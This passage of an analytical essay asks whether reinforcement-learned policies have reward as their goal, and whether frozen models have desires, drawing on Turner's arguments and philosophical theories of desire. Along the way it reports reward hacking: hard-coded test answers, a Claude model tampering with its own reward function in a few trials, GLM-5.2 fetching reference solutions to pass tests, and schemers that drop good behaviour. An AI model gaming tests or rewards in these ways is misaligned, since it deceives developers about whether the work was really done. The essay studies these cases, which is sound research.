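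An actor does not need to share weights with the critic to encode value information, since Procgen actors with separate networks also had features rich in it. Sharing weights also does not guarantee that the actor encodes the crucial information, since the CoinRun agent's shared layers apparently did not represent the coin.

Even complete information about reward would not make reward the actor's goal, because two systems can use the same information differently. The case that reward is the actor's goal would be much stronger if changing the value signal in the shared layers changed the actor's choices to match. At CoinRun's permeable wall, the actor did not follow the critic's forecast.

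### Language models that know about reward

Turner limited the 2022 argument to methods such as PPO, in which the policy does not plan with a model of its environment. Language models present a further difficulty because they are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins.

Turner had argued that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about seeking it. He withdraws this argument in *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) because a pretrained model can already have such thoughts. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

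Turner also argues that most "reward hacking" is weak evidence of reward optimization. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended solution, but it may not be optimizing for the reward itself. An Anthropic experiment gradually led Claude towards tampering with its own reward function, but Claude did this in only 8 of 33,000 trials. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) likewise separates exploiting a faulty reward during training from cheating on a task described in the prompt.

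There are also reasons to expect reward-seeking. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), training may favour a single goal that applies in every context, because training strengthens widely useful patterns of thought more often. A schemer has such a goal too, but also needs reasoning about when to abandon good behaviour. Training never uses that reasoning and may therefore weaken it. Turner recognized in 2022 that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, but added that it would strengthen the rewarded activities just as much.

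The o3 results are the hardest to reconcile with Turner's prediction. After reading that its grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint usually kept its promise, even though this meant failing the task. That behavior nearly meets Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. But the model may have treated the grader's preference as evidence of what the task actually required. One commenter on Turner's follow-up thinks o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts, and would not seize control of its reward if it could.

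A clearer counterexample would be an ordinarily trained model that abandoned its tasks to get reward across many settings, including when it knew that nobody wanted it to. This would refute Turner's prediction, but not the claim that reward-seeking is one possible result of training and has to be shown case by case. It could also be consistent with Ringer's account, in which training can select a model that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with reward.

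### Evaluators that stay active for life

Animals do not normally lose their evaluator when they finish learning a task. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes the brain as a system that keeps learning by reinforcement during its lifetime, with a learning algorithm and reward function that evolution supplied. Byrnes compares this system to an agent with desires and "a little demon" that manipulates them.

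A released actor resembles the agent after the demon has left. It keeps the dispositions it had when training stopped, but new rewards no longer change them. Putting a critic back does not necessarily restore this process, because a system can use an evaluator without learning from its mistakes:

| System | Does a separate evaluator guide current choices? | Does reward still change the system? |
|---|---|---|
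| Two-choice actor after training | No | No |
| PPO actor during training | No | Yes |
| PPO-MCTS text generator | Yes | No |
| AlphaZero during a match | Yes | No |
| Brain, on Byrnes's account | Yes | Yes |

A saved critic that wrongly predicts a good continuation will make the same mistake whenever the same text comes up, because it doesn't learn from the result the way a person can learn to avoid a disappointing restaurant.

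The contrast is less sharp for language models, which can respond to new information in a prompt while their weights stay fixed. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, sometimes gave a different number when a stray field indicated a different reward. Such a change does not carry over to a new conversation unless the software supplies a record of the old one.

### The reward theory of desire

A minority of philosophers think that learning is part of what it means to want something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory identifies desires with dispositions to act. In a common version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A frozen policy could have desires in this sense if it had suitable beliefs and adjusted its actions to them.

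Critics think a disposition to act is not enough to count as a goal. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, but gets no pleasure from it and has no reason to do it. Intuitively, he has no desire to turn on radios. The two-choice actor is much like him, because it tends to pick A but has no belief about what A will achieve.

On Timothy Schroeder's theory, which he later developed with Nomy Arpaly, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that a reward in their sense is anything that triggers this kind of learning. The brain compares the reward it expected with the reward it receives, and the difference changes later behaviour. Suppose an inexperienced dancer makes a good step and his partner smiles. If the smile triggers learning that makes the step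 more likely next time, he desired the smile or something it signifies, such as her approval.

On this theory, a system can have desires even when it isn't learning. Sleeping people keep their desires because their brains are still organized so that the right thought would contribute to a learning signal. A frozen policy isn't organized this way. Nothing in the GLM-5.2 download turns an answer into a reward signal that updates the weights, so the theory implies that the released model has no desires, however purposeful it appears.

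If Z.ai loaded the same weights back into its training software, the combined system might again qualify as having desires. Pausing that software overnight would be like sleep, but releasing the actor alone would be more like removing the brain's reward system. The desire would belong to the combined system, so identical weights could be part of a system with desires on one computer and not on another.

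This is a strange result, but the theory has others. The encyclopedia notes that the theory allows a creature to desire sunny days even if it can neither feel anything nor act. Supporters reply that scientists may discover what desire is, as they do with other natural kinds, even if the answer conflicts with everyday ideas.

### Expected reward and received reward

Pober agrees that desires are states of the reward system, but identifies them with expected reward. In one of Pober's examples, Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child, buys one as an adult. His mouth waters, but he finds the bar too sweet. Pober thinks Homer clearly wanted it. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that he did not, because eating it produced no reward. They could reply that he wanted a certain taste and was wrong about where to find it.

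The disagreement resembles the difference between a reward source and a critic. In CoinRun, under the original theory, the desire would most naturally be for the coin, which triggered the reward. Under Pober's version, it would be for the end of the level, where the critic expected reward. Both answers concern the system in training, and neither implies that the released actor has a desire.

Pober argues that a desire has to cause action before the reward arrives, when only the expected reward is available. This fits AlphaZero, whose forecasts help choose its moves, but not a PPO actor, which chooses actions without using the critic's predictions. In a PPO system, the part that predicts reward and the part that causes action can therefore conflict.

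Arpaly and Schroeder reject equating desire with expected reward because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that desires can represent the world too. Arpaly and Schroeder's objection resembles the reason for doubting that the wall was the CoinRun critic's goal, since the critic's high forecast at the wall may only have been a mistaken prediction of reward.

Addiction shows why this choice matters. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, an addict's reward system keeps predicting more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. They treat this as a faulty prediction rather than an intrinsic desire, and argue that it can reduce the addict's responsibility. The forecasts for X and Y in the two-choice example were wrong in a similar way, and they could produce a preference for B that would survive the critic's removal.

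A frozen model that flexibly pursues an aim is the hardest case for either version of the reward theory. The language model trained to exploit reward models showed some signs of this, because it tended to adopt preferences it had only read about if the article attributed them to a reward model. Supporters of the theory could call this a disposition rather than a desire, but they would then need another concept to explain why a model changes its methods while pursuing the same end, which is one of the main things desires explain in people.

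### Agency that comes from past training

On another view, past learning is enough to give a system a goal. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, from examples of correct outputs, are not. Both kinds learn which outputs to produce for which inputs, but reinforcement learning also responds to how useful an output is, so it produces systems that exploit how their outputs affect what they observe next.

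The bookshelf robot could still move back to get a wider view after its critic was gone, so this kind of agency should survive the end of training.

The training method does not settle every case, though. The two-choice actor learned by reinforcement, but it receives no later input that its choice could affect. DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers, yet under ideal conditions it gives a language model the same probabilities as reinforcement learning with the corresponding reward. If two networks behave identically, it is hard to see why only one should be an agent. The training method may be better treated as evidence of agency than as part of its definition.

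*Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* recommends the neutral term "policy" for a trained system, because calling the system an "agent" assumes that its training method produces agents.

### The standard as the developer's

The standard may also remain with the people who trained the system. They choose the reward source, notice when the results are wrong, and retrain it. On this view, the released actor is like a tool that its maker periodically inspects and adjusts, and the maker's standard can shape it even if it has no goal.

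This explains how developers can recognize a bad reward. GLM-5.2 passed its tests by fetching reference solutions, but Z.ai's team considered that cheating and blocked it, so their standard must have differed from the one their tests applied. Similarly, the CoinRun researchers knew that the agent was supposed to get the coin, regardless of what its networks had learned.

The view is less convincing as an account of where the whole standard is. Outsiders with the right checkpoints can use the log-ratio to recover how training ranked answers, without asking the developer. The released DeepSeekMath-V2 model can apply much of its verifier's standard to new proofs, and Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce a long document about its intended values. In these cases the developer had the standard, and the model also had at least part of it.

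The developer's standard also cannot explain what an actor does between training runs. An observer trying to predict the next answer of the model trained to exploit reward models would need to know what that model had learned, and knowing that Anthropic disapproves of such exploitation would help little.

Retraining also gives the developer less control once the weights are public. Z.ai can correct the next version of GLM but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with enough computing power can train those copies with a different reward source, and the Charter experiments suggest that a small amount of new data may be enough to change them.
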